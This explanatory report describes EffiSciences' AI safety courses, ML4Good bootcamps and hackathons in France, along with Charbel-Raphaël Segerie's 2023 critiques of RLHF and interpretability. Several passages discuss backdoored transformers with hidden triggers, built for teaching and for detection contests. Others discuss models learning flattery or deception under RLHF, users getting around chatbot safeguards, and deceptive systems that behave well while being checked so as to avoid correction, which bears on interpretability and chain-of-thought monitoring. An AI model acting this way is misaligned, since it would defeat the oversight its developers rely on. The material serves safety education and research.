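# EffiSciences in 2023: AI safety courses and bootcamps in France

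## EffiSciences and French AI safety before 2023

EffiSciences is a French non-profit association that began work in January 2022 and taught AI safety to students at some of the most selective institutions in France. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. In this area, EffiSciences mostly did field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and training them rather than doing the research. By mid-2023 its programmes included ML4Good, a ten-day residential bootcamp, and the Turing Seminar, an accredited university course. Its AI safety work grew into a separate Paris centre, CeSIA, in 2024.

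*Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) gives the association's mission as mobilising scientific research "to overcome the most pressing issues of the century", and lists AI safety, biological risks and climate change as its subjects. When it was published on 30 June 2023, the association had about 20 volunteers and four employees. It is the fullest account of the association's first eighteen months. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet were members, so the figures and judgements are the association's own, though they are frank about what went badly.

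Jérémy Andréoletti, a doctoral student in computational biology at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, co-founded EffiSciences. In an online profile, Andréoletti describes it as an organisation for promoting high-impact research in France, and mentions a report and a seminar on "mission-driven research", which starts from a problem in the world. Andréoletti also helped start a group at the ENS for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Siméon Campos was another founder, according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Fellow Simeon Campos*, and later founded SaferAI, which works on auditing and risk management for general-purpose AI.

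Charbel-Raphaël Segerie headed the AI safety unit and led most of the AI projects from the start. Diane Letourneur headed the unit on biological risks and taught a seminar on them at the ENS. The director, Florent Berthet, had earlier co-founded the French effective altruism organisation. EffiSciences described these roles in a later funding application on Manifund, a website where charitable projects seek grants. In the application, it named AI and biological risks as the problems it wanted researchers to work on, and no longer included climate change.

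### Why a few schools mattered

The two main routes into French higher education are universities and grandes écoles. Universities take most of their students straight from school, while grandes écoles select a small number competitively, typically through national exams taken after two or three years of preparatory classes. The Écoles normales supérieures are grandes écoles with a tradition of training researchers and teachers. The two relevant here are ENS Ulm, in central Paris, and ENS Paris-Saclay, south of the city, which is also home to the MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. Recruiters can therefore reach a good part of the next generation of French AI researchers through a few classes.

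Dana and colleagues call the MVA the most prestigious AI programme in France and expect many of its students to become top AI researchers. CeSIA later ranked ENS Ulm first in the country for mathematics and computer science. Both judgements come from people who taught at these places and gained from their prestige. The rankings are also imprecise. Dana and colleagues place their courses in the country's "top 3 universities" at one point and count the two ENS among the top four at another, though the argument for going there doesn't depend on the exact order.

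Internships and doctoral places in AI safety were scarce, and Dana and colleagues concluded that only extremely able and motivated people would get them. They advised other field-builders to expect most of their impact from a very small number of students, whom an organiser can often recognise in advance. If this is right, a school that admits students through a hard mathematics exam has already done part of the selection. The exam does not test whether students care about AI risk, so the association used its own events to find those who did.

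AI safety also lacked the academic standing that AI ethics already had in France, where a professor could teach AI ethics and find support for research on it. EffiSciences hoped that the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could gain the same standing, because students would then no longer have to choose between the field and an academic career. A course that counts towards a degree at the ENS might bring this about, but a student club cannot.

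In its Manifund application, EffiSciences maintained that France had some of the best researchers in the world, especially in mathematics and computer science, but no AI safety "pipeline" until the association began to build one. By "pipeline" it meant a route from first hearing of the problem to working on it. EffiSciences was asking for money when it made this claim. The claim is also about recruitment and training, and does not cover relevant research that French laboratories may already have been doing under other names.

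### Two borrowed models

EffiSciences took the technical side of its teaching from an American bootcamp and the arguments about risk from a British reading course.

The bootcamp was MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. In AI safety, a system is usually called aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran the first MLAB with Lightcone Infrastructure in Berkeley, California, from 3 to 22 January 2022, the month EffiSciences started. Redwood Research's announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, offered to cover all expenses for about 20 people, and 28 took part. The second round, in August 2022, had room for about 40.

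Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and readings. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* describes suitable applicants as strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Participants learned by building small things from a carefully ordered list of exercises. Buck Shlegeris, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, preferred this to reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones, because learners find out much sooner whether something works.

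After the first round, Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, even though about two-thirds of those attending were students who could not yet take a job. That was a good result for three weeks, but Redwood was an employer as well as a teacher, and EffiSciences could copy the exercises more easily than the jobs. EffiSciences had a direct link to MLAB through Segerie, who worked there as a teaching assistant in Berkeley and designed the programme for ML4Good.

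The reading course was AGI Safety Fundamentals, or AGISF. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do a wide range of tasks beyond those it was trained on. Richard Ngo compiled the curriculum, and an effective altruism group in Cambridge ran the course online. The 2022 version had eight weeks of readings and a final project. Each week, participants prepared for about two hours, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The course required no background in machine learning and did not teach programming.

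The first weeks covered the reasons for concern. One is the difficulty of writing a reward that captures what people want from a complex task. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system may learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training, even when the reward itself is right. The readings then covered how such failures could become catastrophes, and then proposed remedies.

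Two of the remedies recur throughout EffiSciences' later work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Ngo assigned the fourth week to learning from humans, the fifth to breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can judge, and the sixth to interpretability. An earlier outline, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, describes several techniques for training on human data as improvements on ordinary reinforcement learning, each with weaknesses that stop it from solving the whole problem.

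MLAB taught people to build neural networks and AGISF taught the reasons someone might worry about them, so a graduate of one could easily lack what the other provided. ML4Good combined parts of both in one camp, with programming by day and a summary of AGISF among the evening sessions. The Turing Seminar turned AGISF into lectures and exercises for a degree course.

### The first experiments, autumn 2022

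One of the association's first large events was a hackathon in October 2022, a short competition in which teams work on a technical problem. About 150 students came, according to Dana and colleagues, and they heard talks by the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong. The partner, "42 AI", was almost certainly 42AI, a student association at the Paris programming school 42. It dates from 2017 and aims to spread knowledge of artificial intelligence within the school, according to its page *L'association*. It is easy to confuse with Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded. Aligned AI's benchmark inspired a later competition on the same topic, which EffiSciences' *New hackathon* describes.

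The topic was robustness under distribution shift, which means making a model work when the data it is used on differ from its training data. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), written for that later competition, illustrates the problem with a medical case. Developers trained a network on chest X-rays to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the X-ray as a straight line, so drains and collapsed lungs went together in the training data. A network tends to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, and a straight line is much simpler than a collapsed lung, so the network learned to find drains.

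As long as the test images come from the same kind of patient, the network scores well and nobody notices that it is detecting the drain instead of the disease. Then a hospital uses it on people who have not yet been treated, and it classifies the sick ones as healthy because they have no drain. These are the patients for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. The training data fitted "find the disease" and "find the drain" equally well, and contained nothing to show which one the developers intended.

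This was a clever choice of subject for an AI safety group because students can work on it with ordinary image classifiers and without accepting any view about future superhuman machines. It also has the same structure as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that has learned the wrong goal looks fine until the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. EffiSciences used its hackathons to introduce both ideas.

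The format was a disappointing way to recruit people. Dana and colleagues count three people who became highly involved in AI safety through this event and the later competition. They put the cost at about €12,000, apparently for both, and judge that they spent too much time and money for the result. The attendance figure is a little uncertain, since their text gives about 150 students for October alone and their summary table gives 150 for the two events together. They would now hold a "thinkathon" instead, where students would discuss the risks in depth rather than work with PyTorch, the programming library for neural networks. They did see a lasting benefit in the scale of the events, which made the association known to French institutions that had never heard of it.

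A smaller event followed at ENS Ulm on the weekend of 11 November 2022. Apart Research, which organises international AI safety hackathons, supplied the format and a $2,000 prize fund, and EffiSciences provided a room. *AI Interpretability Hackathon ENS Ulm*, EffiSciences' invitation, included among its suggested questions why a neural network encodes several independent concepts in a single neuron. Teams of up to six had until Sunday lunchtime to submit a report. The judging criteria gave double weight to the argument for why a result mattered to safety. EffiSciences teams took first and fourth place in the interpretability contest.

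Dana and colleagues rate the Apart events as cheap and excellent, but for a different audience, students who already knew about the risks and had the technical skills to start research. Beginners at the October hackathon were asked to do technical work before they had much reason to care about it.

The other experiment that November was the Lovelace programme, which consisted of four self-study groups of five students each. Most of the students had already attended an ML4Good camp. They were to work on AI safety projects, discuss them every week, and hold the other members of their group to account. The organisers hoped this would reduce the need for mentors, who were in short supply.

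The groups that met remotely interacted less, had trouble finding times to meet and soon stopped meeting. Some students, once on their own, lost initiative and dropped out for lack of time and motivation. The organisers had left the groups free to ask for advice whenever they needed it, but the groups didn't ask. This made the other two problems worse, because no one outside a group could notice that it was struggling.

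A Lovelace group was about the size of an AGISF group and was supposed to meet as often, but it had no facilitator and no set reading. Dana and colleagues recommend a minimum to read or do each week, encouragement to hold weekly meetings, and mentoring at least every three weeks, which would largely supply both. With only twenty students and no comparison group, we can't tell which of these would have helped most. Meeting in person seems to have mattered. In the spring of 2023 the association began gathering people at ENS Ulm every Friday for a talk, a discussion and an afternoon of working side by side, and attendance rose from a couple of people to about 15 within two months.

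### The ExTRA plan

By June 2023 EffiSciences had arranged its activities into a sequence it called ExTRA: exposure, technical upskilling, research, and alignment. Students first hear about the problem, then learn the skills to work on it, then do research meant to help make AI systems safe. Dana and colleagues present this as their theory of change at that date, so it is better read as an order the association arrived at during its first eighteen months than as a plan it followed from January 2022.

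Nearly all of the work so far belonged to the first two steps. The October hackathon was mainly exposure, and the Lovelace groups were an attempt at upskilling. In the association's experience, the two were hard to separate. Dana and colleagues argue that much of a bootcamp's value came from getting people started by showing them they could be doing meaningful work within two years, and that this mattered at least as much as the technical knowledge they gained.

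For the third step, EffiSciences had one research intern and wanted to take on more and open research positions of its own. It intended to leave the final steps to other organisations, in particular the promotion of concrete measures in AI governance, the laws and institutions that control how people develop and use AI. It also planned to spend more on governance in the coming year, but most of the new work was to be training days and outreach to schools of political science, which is exposure and upskilling again for different students.

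## Courses, hackathons and bootcamps in 2023

EffiSciences taught AI safety in formats ranging from a single day of talks to a university course. It also ran ten-day residential bootcamps to teach students to program neural networks, and hackathons where students could try some AI safety work themselves.

### The Turing Seminar

The Turing Seminar had ten two-hour sessions. Segerie was the main teacher and made about a thousand slides for it. By June 2023, EffiSciences had taught the course to 40 students across ENS Ulm, ENS Paris-Saclay and the MVA, according to Dana and colleagues. Classes averaged about 13 students.

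The course began with what the best AI systems could already do, then covered threat models, which are accounts of how AI systems might cause serious harm. It ended with interpretability, both for networks that process images and for transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

EffiSciences' mid-2023 document *An overview of AI risks* covers capabilities and threats in the same order and is probably close to what the students heard. One of its examples of progress is a simple physics question about what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Some well-known AI scientists had said in January 2022 that even a "GPT5000" would be unable to answer it, but ChatGPT answered it correctly less than a year later.

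The overview sorts risks by who would be responsible for them. Criminals or states may use AI to do harm on purpose. Developers may try to use it responsibly and still lose control, because nobody yet knows how to align a system reliably. Even if every developer behaves well, harm may come from interactions between many systems, such as the feedback loops in the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

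Most of the theory concerns loss of control, which EffiSciences traces to the same two flaws covered in the first weeks of AGISF. One is specification gaming, where the goal is badly written. For instance, a recommendation system that maximises clicks may do little for its users' well-being. The other is goal misgeneralisation, which EffiSciences illustrates with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level. An agent rewarded for reaching the coin may learn only to run to the end. EffiSciences labels several of the more alarming possibilities, including deception and resistance to shutdown, as risks from future systems. That was sensible for an audience of mathematics students, who would want to know which of these had been observed.

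Dana and colleagues stress that even an academic course has to be interactive. They recommend ten-minute student discussions in some sessions and exercises at the end of each part. EffiSciences also worked with other researchers on an AI safety final exam for their own course, and Segerie assessed technical safety projects in the MVA's course on responsible machine learning. The exam and projects reached students who had not signed up for an AI safety seminar.

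The seminar was not very efficient at getting people involved. Dana and colleagues attributed this partly to a lack of internships, because many of the best students wanted to stay in France and could not find one there related to AI safety. They valued the course more for the credibility it gave them with the universities, and took it as proof that topics such as mechanistic interpretability were mature enough to teach. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the syllabus, because a department can accept a course for its technical half without having a view on the threat models.

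Dana and colleagues describe EffiSciences as the only organisation to have taught academic courses on these topics in France. Segerie's speaker biography on *Losing Control*, AI-Phi's page for a later talk, calls the ENS course the first accredited one of its kind in the European Union. Both claims are self-descriptions, and the European one would be hard to check.

By June 2023, EffiSciences had started on a textbook and was sharing its course material so that groups at other universities could run similar courses. The textbook made sense because other teachers would find it hard to use one lecturer's thousand slides.

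The seminar ran again that autumn at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, and finished with a hackathon on 11 and 12 November. According to *Results from the Turing Seminar hackathon*, 44 participants submitted 28 projects. The three earlier courses had taught fewer people combined. The organisers gave students a list of topics, instead of letting them choose their own as in the previous year, and thought this improved the work.

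David Heurtel-Depeiges's project, the most technical of those the organisers highlighted, addressed neurons that respond to several unrelated things. It used dictionary learning, which breaks the activity of many neurons down into a larger set of "features", in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Heurtel-Depeiges applied the method to an image network and examined 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random. Of the features, 46 were interpretable and stood for a single thing, compared with 2 of the neurons. Deciding what counts as interpretable takes some judgement, but judgement alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

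Gurvan Richardeau and Raphaël Pesah analysed press coverage and found that about 71% of articles on AGI presented it as a good thing and 23% as a cause for worry. Another pair of students wrote a rebuttal of Segerie's criticism of interpretability research, and Segerie replied in the comments on their document. Other students summarised the European Union's AI Act or the debate over open-source models, and one team wrote a short story about a deceptive AI.

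The organisers were delighted that students had gone from knowing nothing about AI safety to making "valuable contributions" in two months. Most of the projects they selected are reviews of existing work, so the contribution was usually a clear summary. That is a fair result for one weekend, and the projects were a better test of students' understanding than an exam on the slides would have been.

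### A day, or a weekend

The training day was a one-day, less technical version of the Turing Seminar. EffiSciences had held three by June 2023, for 45 students in total. Each was a dense series of talks on why AI safety matters, with examples of technical problems and possible solutions, and exercises to help students absorb the material. Segerie gave one of these series at ENS Ulm and posted the lectures on YouTube, in French.

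Each day cost about €100, or roughly €7 a student, all of it for food. The main demand on the organisers was the time they spent preparing the talks and workshops. Dana and colleagues thought the format was an efficient way to learn a lot and a good way to filter candidates for the ML4Good camps. Students who give up a day to hear about AI risk have shown some interest in it, and the organisers have had several hours to talk to them. The team planned to hold the days regularly.

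EffiSciences reached about 250 students with introductory lectures, which it adapted from Rohin Shah's for people new to machine learning. Dana and colleagues think these lectures were not very successful, because the speaker gets no quick feedback and people seem to need one-to-one contact before they get involved. Talks for researchers, with guests including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought in senior academics and led to some collaborations.

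On 27 and 28 May 2023, EffiSciences ran a weekend on interpretability in Paris. One participant described it session by session in *A Weekend on Neural Network Interpretability* (2023). Saturday began with an introduction to AI risk, which presented interpretability as a possible defence against goal misgeneralisation, because people who can see what a network has learned may catch a wrong goal before it does damage.

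The group then worked through a programming notebook on Grad-CAM, a method that shows which parts of an image mattered most for a network's answer. The exercise was directly linked to the argument, because Grad-CAM would probably highlight the drain when applied to the network that had learned to find chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

The teachers covered transformers on Saturday afternoon, when the participant's brain was already "fried", and went over them again on Sunday morning before introducing the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces a prediction only after the last one. The logit lens converts the activity at earlier layers into predictions too, so people can see how the prediction changes from layer to layer. Participants applied it to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The same participant found it much simpler than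 Grad-CAM but was less sure whether to believe the results.

On Sunday afternoon the teachers covered more papers on transformers than the participant could absorb, and the participant remembered little of them. The group also discussed the worry that interpretability may be less useful for making AI safe than for attracting machine learning people to safety, because they find it "cool". The participant had come mainly for technical details and left still unsure how to argue that AI is dangerous. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that two days were too short for someone new to transformers to learn how they work and how to interpret them.

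### Ten days in a rented house

ML4Good gave participants more time to work on AI safety. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees lived together in a rented house, usually in the countryside, and spent most of the day working on the subject or discussing it. Technical sessions took about seven hours a day at the start of the camp. The evenings included the summary of AGISF, talks on the safety literature, and presentations by machine learning researchers.

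*ML for Good*, EffiSciences' prospectus for an early French camp, gives a day-by-day programme. Participants arrive in the afternoon for drinks and a barbecue. On the first full day they learn the basics of PyTorch and build a ResNet, a standard network for recognising images. On the second they write their own versions of the algorithms that adjust a network during training, then learn to attack networks, for example by planting a backdoor, which makes a network misbehave whenever a hidden pattern appears in the input.

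Trainees spent the third day building GPT-2 from scratch and the fourth experimenting with language models. On the fifth morning they studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and they had the afternoon off. The sixth day covered interpretability, including the logit lens. By then the trainees had written a transformer themselves, unlike the people at the Paris weekend.

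Trainees spent the seventh day of the camp reading the safety literature and discussing rival research agendas, and the last two days choosing and working on a small project. The prospectus also lists outdoor activities and workshops on rationality and forecasting.

Applicants needed strong motivation, a little programming experience, and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics. EffiSciences told people who were unsure about their programming to apply anyway. It also found the camp useful for people interested in governance, who gained some understanding of how AI systems work.

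The camp was free for participants, and EffiSciences could help with travel costs. It cost the association about €900 per participant, or around €16,000 for a camp of 18. Dana and colleagues describe this as far cheaper than MLAB.

ML4Good was also much shorter than MLAB, which scheduled between 120 and 144 hours of programming over three weeks. ML4Good had six technical days of about seven hours each, minus a free afternoon, for a total of around 40 hours. EffiSciences told applicants that it had "compressed" MLAB's technical programme into ten days, but participants could not have completed three weeks of exercises in a third of the time, especially as they were less experienced programmers.

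Dana and colleagues chose this because they thought most of a camp's impact came from getting people started, and they preferred to continue the learning afterwards through study groups and hackathons. If they are right, the second and third weeks of a bootcamp add much less than the first, and the money is better spent on another camp.

The value of a short camp depends on what comes after it, and the Lovelace groups, which were meant to keep former trainees working, had mostly fallen apart. The Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, which members called "Frid'AIs", worked better for people living in Paris. They had a fixed time and place and always included a talk, so nobody had to organise their own study. They were little help to trainees who went home to other cities, and this became a bigger problem once the camps began to recruit abroad.

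### From France to Switzerland and Germany

The first two French camps had 36 participants in total. The first almost certainly took place in the second half of 2022. EffiSciences advertised a camp for French speakers with a deadline of 2 July, before it had set a date or place, and ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* gives 2022 as the year the project began. Most of the students in the Lovelace groups had already attended a camp by November. The date of the second camp is less clear, but it was over by the end of June 2023.

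The third camp was the first that EffiSciences aimed at an international audience. It was scheduled for 31 July to 9 August 2023 at Utopia Campus in Chaignes, a village in Normandy about 40 minutes from Paris by public transport. Applications closed on 15 June, and the organisers expected about 20 participants. Dana and colleagues were impressed by the standard of the applicants and therefore recommended holding camps in English. An English-speaking camp can choose from students all over Europe, rather than relying on a few schools where the organisers already know people, as French-speaking camps do.

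Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group at the Swiss technical university EPFL, grew out of the first French camp. It ran an ML4Good bootcamp in Switzerland in February 2023 with help from EffiSciences, and planned another for September. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended a grant of $21,092 for a ten-day bootcamp by the group. The grant notice is undated, so it could be for either camp. The sum is roughly what a full camp would cost at EffiSciences' figure of €900 per participant.

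The German camp ran from 24 August to 3 September. Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner organised it with EffiSciences' help. *Apply to ML4G Germany* describes seven days on deep learning followed by three on the AI safety literature, with projects on subjects such as the interpretability of language models. The organisers valued motivation over experience and offered material to study beforehand. Food, lodging and teaching were free, and participants paid for their own travel unless the cost would have kept them from attending.

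These dates fit Segerie's count of three camps in France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany. The three camps abroad all took place within little more than a year of the first camp. EffiSciences made the camps easy to copy by offering local groups teachers, a programme, programming notebooks and advice on logistics, and it hoped to help start camps in Italy and India next. The local group had to find the house, the money and the students. The Lausanne group could do this because some of its members had been trainees themselves.

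### Hackathons

After its large hackathon in October 2022, EffiSciences ran a second one on the same subject, robustness under distribution shift. Its partner was the Collège de France, a Paris research institution that gives free public lectures. The hackathon was remote and lasted two months, which gave students far more time than a weekend, and it also served as an assignment in an AI course, which gave them a reason to finish. But organisers have little chance to get to know participants in a remote competition. Dana and colleagues came to think one-to-one contact was essential, and they did not prioritise new hackathons of their own.

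The four hackathons that EffiSciences hosted for Apart Research were much less work. Their subjects were interpretability, verification, mechanistic interpretability and governance. EffiSciences only had to book a university room, and Apart Research paid for the food.

At the ENS Ulm hackathon in November 2022, for example, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave an online introductory talk for all the sites on Friday evening. EffiSciences kept its room open from 9 a.m. to midnight. After submitting their reports on Sunday, teams spent the afternoon assessing one another's work and heard the results at 6 p.m.

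*Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports that the hackathon had about 70 participants and 25 projects across all sites. The 28 people who answered a survey afterwards put their chance of working on interpretability at 60% on average, up from 52.5% before the weekend. Since their average was already above 50%, they didn't need much persuading, and a hackathon like this is more useful for giving people practice.

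EffiSciences' teams won three prizes: second place for governance, and the first and fourth places that Dana and colleagues list under interpretability. Those last two probably came from another event, because none of the winning teams in the November results has an obvious link to EffiSciences, and Apart Research lists a team that included Segerie in fourth place at its hackathon on testing AI systems. That hackathon took place in Paris and elsewhere from 16 to 18 December 2022, and is presumably the event that EffiSciences called "verification".

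Segerie's team built a small collection of transformers with hidden triggers and used it to test ways of detecting the triggers. They offered €50 to the first person to propose a way to find the trigger in one of their models. The project listed first, by Agatha Duzan, Matthieu David and Jonathan Claybrough, tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to determine whether the model represents a statement as true. When they tried it on moral judgements, the clear-cut cases fell into two groups and the ambiguous ones spread out in between, as one would hope from a method that measures something real.

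The testing hackathon had only 11 entries, so taking two of the top four places is less striking than it sounds. Second place in the governance hackathon was probably harder to win, since Apart Research's *AI Governance* page lists 47 entries.

According to Dana and colleagues, nobody had finished and published any of the proposals from these weekends by June 2023. Turning a weekend's report into a paper takes months more work, usually with a supervisor, and a hackathon doesn't provide that time or supervision.

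## Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's LessWrong posts on RLHF and interpretability

Besides running the AI safety unit and teaching the Turing Seminar, Segerie wrote for LessWrong, a web forum where people who work on AI safety criticize one another's plans. Two posts from 2023 discuss approaches to AI safety that recur in the association's teaching. In January, Segerie catalogued what can go wrong with RLHF, and in August argued that the field was putting far too much effort into interpretability, which Segerie's own course taught.

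### What RLHF does and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behavior. For most things people care about, nobody can write this rule down, so RLHF learns it from examples. The system produces pairs of outputs, and people pick the better one in each pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring the preferred output higher than the rejected one. Finally, they train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so people don't have to judge each one.

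With language models, developers usually add a brake to the last step. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much this stage of training has changed the probabilities the model gives to different texts. The developers choose β, the weight on this divergence. If β is small, the model can change a great deal to increase the reward, and if it is large, the model hardly learns from the feedback.

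Segerie's *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) begins with RLHF's successes. Researchers used about 900 pieces of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. When they spent two hours writing a reward function by hand instead, the robot's backflip was less elegant. Politeness is also hard to define, yet RLHF taught ChatGPT a rough version of it.

The post then lists twenty problems. Some come from the unreliability of current systems, including ordinary mistakes by chatbots. Reinforcement learning adds others because it rewards whatever wins approval, which may include flattery or deception. The people giving feedback make systematic errors and may be unable to judge work beyond their abilities. RLHF may also change a model only superficially, since anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the network, can cheaply train it in another direction. The remaining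 problems concern getting a very capable system to pursue a chosen goal and how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Segerie notes that no other technique for language models had solved these either.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, described an OpenAI language model that researchers had trained to write positive text. After the training, it steered every prompt towards a wedding party, because text about wedding parties earned the highest reward. The reward measured only how positive the text was, not whether it suited the prompt. A larger β would have kept the model closer to ordinary writing, but Segerie finds the choice of β arbitrary, and no value of β would fix this flaw in the reward.

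Segerie was unsure how much the wedding parties mattered and would have worried more about a model that tended towards something bad in itself. It seemed more serious that users could easily get round ChatGPT's safeguards, though Segerie expected better engineering to fix much of that. Segerie was also fairly unconcerned about shutdown, because people can easily judge whether a system lets them switch it off and so should be able to teach this through RLHF, at least to a robot about as capable as ChatGPT. This gives little reason to expect the same of much more capable systems, whose behaviour in new situations is among the listed problems.

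Segerie wanted to reduce the list to two or three main problems but admitted to being too confused to do it. Six months later, Segerie co-authored a long survey with Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The survey divides the problems more neatly, by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy, which is the system that people will use. It also separates problems that researchers could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that call for a different approach. Casper and colleagues consider a model's tendency to settle on a narrow range of outputs solvable, while they class as fundamental the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree.

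### The case against interpretability

Segerie begins the August post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by recalling how, after he gave a talk on threat models followed by a presentation on interpretability, someone in the audience asked what the point of the second part was. Neel Nanda had published a list of 20 possible answers, or "theories of impact", which are ways that interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. Segerie disagrees with most of them, and says he made some of the post's claims too strong so that readers would argue with them.

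One of Nanda's answers was that understanding current networks would help people predict future ones. His example was the induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, just as the model becomes much better at copying. Segerie replies that researchers found this jump by testing behaviour, when they asked the model to repeat a random series of tokens (fragments of text). Interpretability explained a change they could already measure. His reply answers Nanda's example well, but it is a weaker guide to the future because it extrapolates from a few years' work in a young field.

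Segerie puts more weight on deception. The fear is that a system with the wrong goal will behave well while people are checking it, since that is the best way to avoid correction until it can act on that goal. Tests of behaviour could miss such a system, so many researchers hoped to find the deception by looking inside it. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a debate a month later with an interpretability researcher at Apollo, Segerie was invited to open with the strongest argument and argued that auditing for deception is out of reach.

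The post draws much of this argument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive system need not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a system that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, yet still take the opportunity when it comes.

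Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a network and check for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that a feature is not dangerous by itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may mean that the network is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation probably depends on many ordinary features, such as knowledge of the date, and removing them would make the model less useful.

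Even small cases were hard to explain. Researchers had traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". Segerie estimated that explaining the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. The analysis covers only one word and does not explain why those two names were the candidates.

Segerie also thinks interpretability could do harm. It can give people a false sense of understanding, and laboratories can use safety research to look responsible while they build more powerful systems. Its discoveries may also make models more capable. The logit lens, which ML4Good taught, had not led to a way of detecting deception, but engineers had used a very similar method to make language models run faster. Induction heads had helped researchers design better networks. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who defends the field in *Assessing skeptical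 views of interpretability research*, also credits induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers, but counts this in interpretability's favour.

Segerie's complaint closest to EffiSciences' own work is that too many beginners choose interpretability. At ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical ones. All the students at the last three ML4Good camps had started out interested in it, and Segerie admits, "I have redirected too many people to it". But nobody used interpretability on problems like the chest drains when Segerie nudged participants to do so at two hackathons, though Segerie acknowledges that this is weak evidence.

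Segerie finds interpretability most useful for outreach, as an engaging introduction to AI research. Segerie used it in class and already had enough material for ten hours of teaching. Segerie compares it to a honeypot for technical people, most of whom would then do better to work on something else. This is awkward for a teacher, because students who come for interpretability may well want to stay with it.

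Segerie's main technical alternative is to monitor what models write. Language models often solve hard problems better if they first reason step by step in English, called a chain of thought. Segerie expected that the first systems able to plan a catastrophe would need to write out some of their reasoning, where people could check it. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis, gave it a 20% chance of being true. Segerie gave it about 60% and wanted training methods and regulation to make it more likely.

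The post also recommends attacking models to find their weaknesses, building tests for dangerous capabilities, and doing the technical work that regulators need. The underlying aim is to slow AI development. Segerie argues that enough coordination would keep humanity safe, but that even with perfect interpretability, somebody could still build a dangerous system.

### Ngo, ARENA and Hubinger reply

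Ngo, who compiled the AGISF curriculum, objected to the whole way of reasoning. He argued that breakthroughs open up uses nobody could have imagined beforehand. Galileo would have struggled to name a practical use for astronomy, and nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo considered interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. Segerie answered that the argument "proves too much", since it could be used to defend almost any research, and that people still have to examine each agenda's difficulties and weigh its benefits against its harms.

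Segerie has the stronger argument about how to divide a limited number of researchers, because Ngo's argument does not address how many should work on interpretability. Ngo even agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. But Ngo also complained that Segerie merely asserted the value of the post's alternatives, and this is largely true. Segerie conceded this for governance and hoped to argue the case in another post.

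The organiser of ARENA's latest round disputed what the 14 projects showed. According to the organiser, the projects were meant to give participants engineering skills and practice at group work, and many participants chose interpretability because they had been around people doing interesting work on it. After the programme, some participants had a higher opinion of interpretability and some a lower one, while their opinions of technical safety research as a whole rose more consistently. This is a fair defence of the projects as training, and it would also apply to the short projects at the end of an ML4Good camp, but it does not establish whether participants later moved on to other subjects.

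Hubinger also replied. Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger thought the other methods were even harder. A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to write out its deception in a form anyone can read.

### The dispute since 2023

In a later review for LessWrong's annual look back at older posts, Segerie was still very happy to have written the post, but conceded that some claims had become incorrect and that progress in interpretability looked more feasible. The main reason was the sparse autoencoder, a form of the dictionary learning that a Turing Seminar student had applied to an image network. Another was representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept and adjust it to change a model's behaviour. Segerie still saw big problems with sparse autoencoders and stood by the post's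 advice on priorities.

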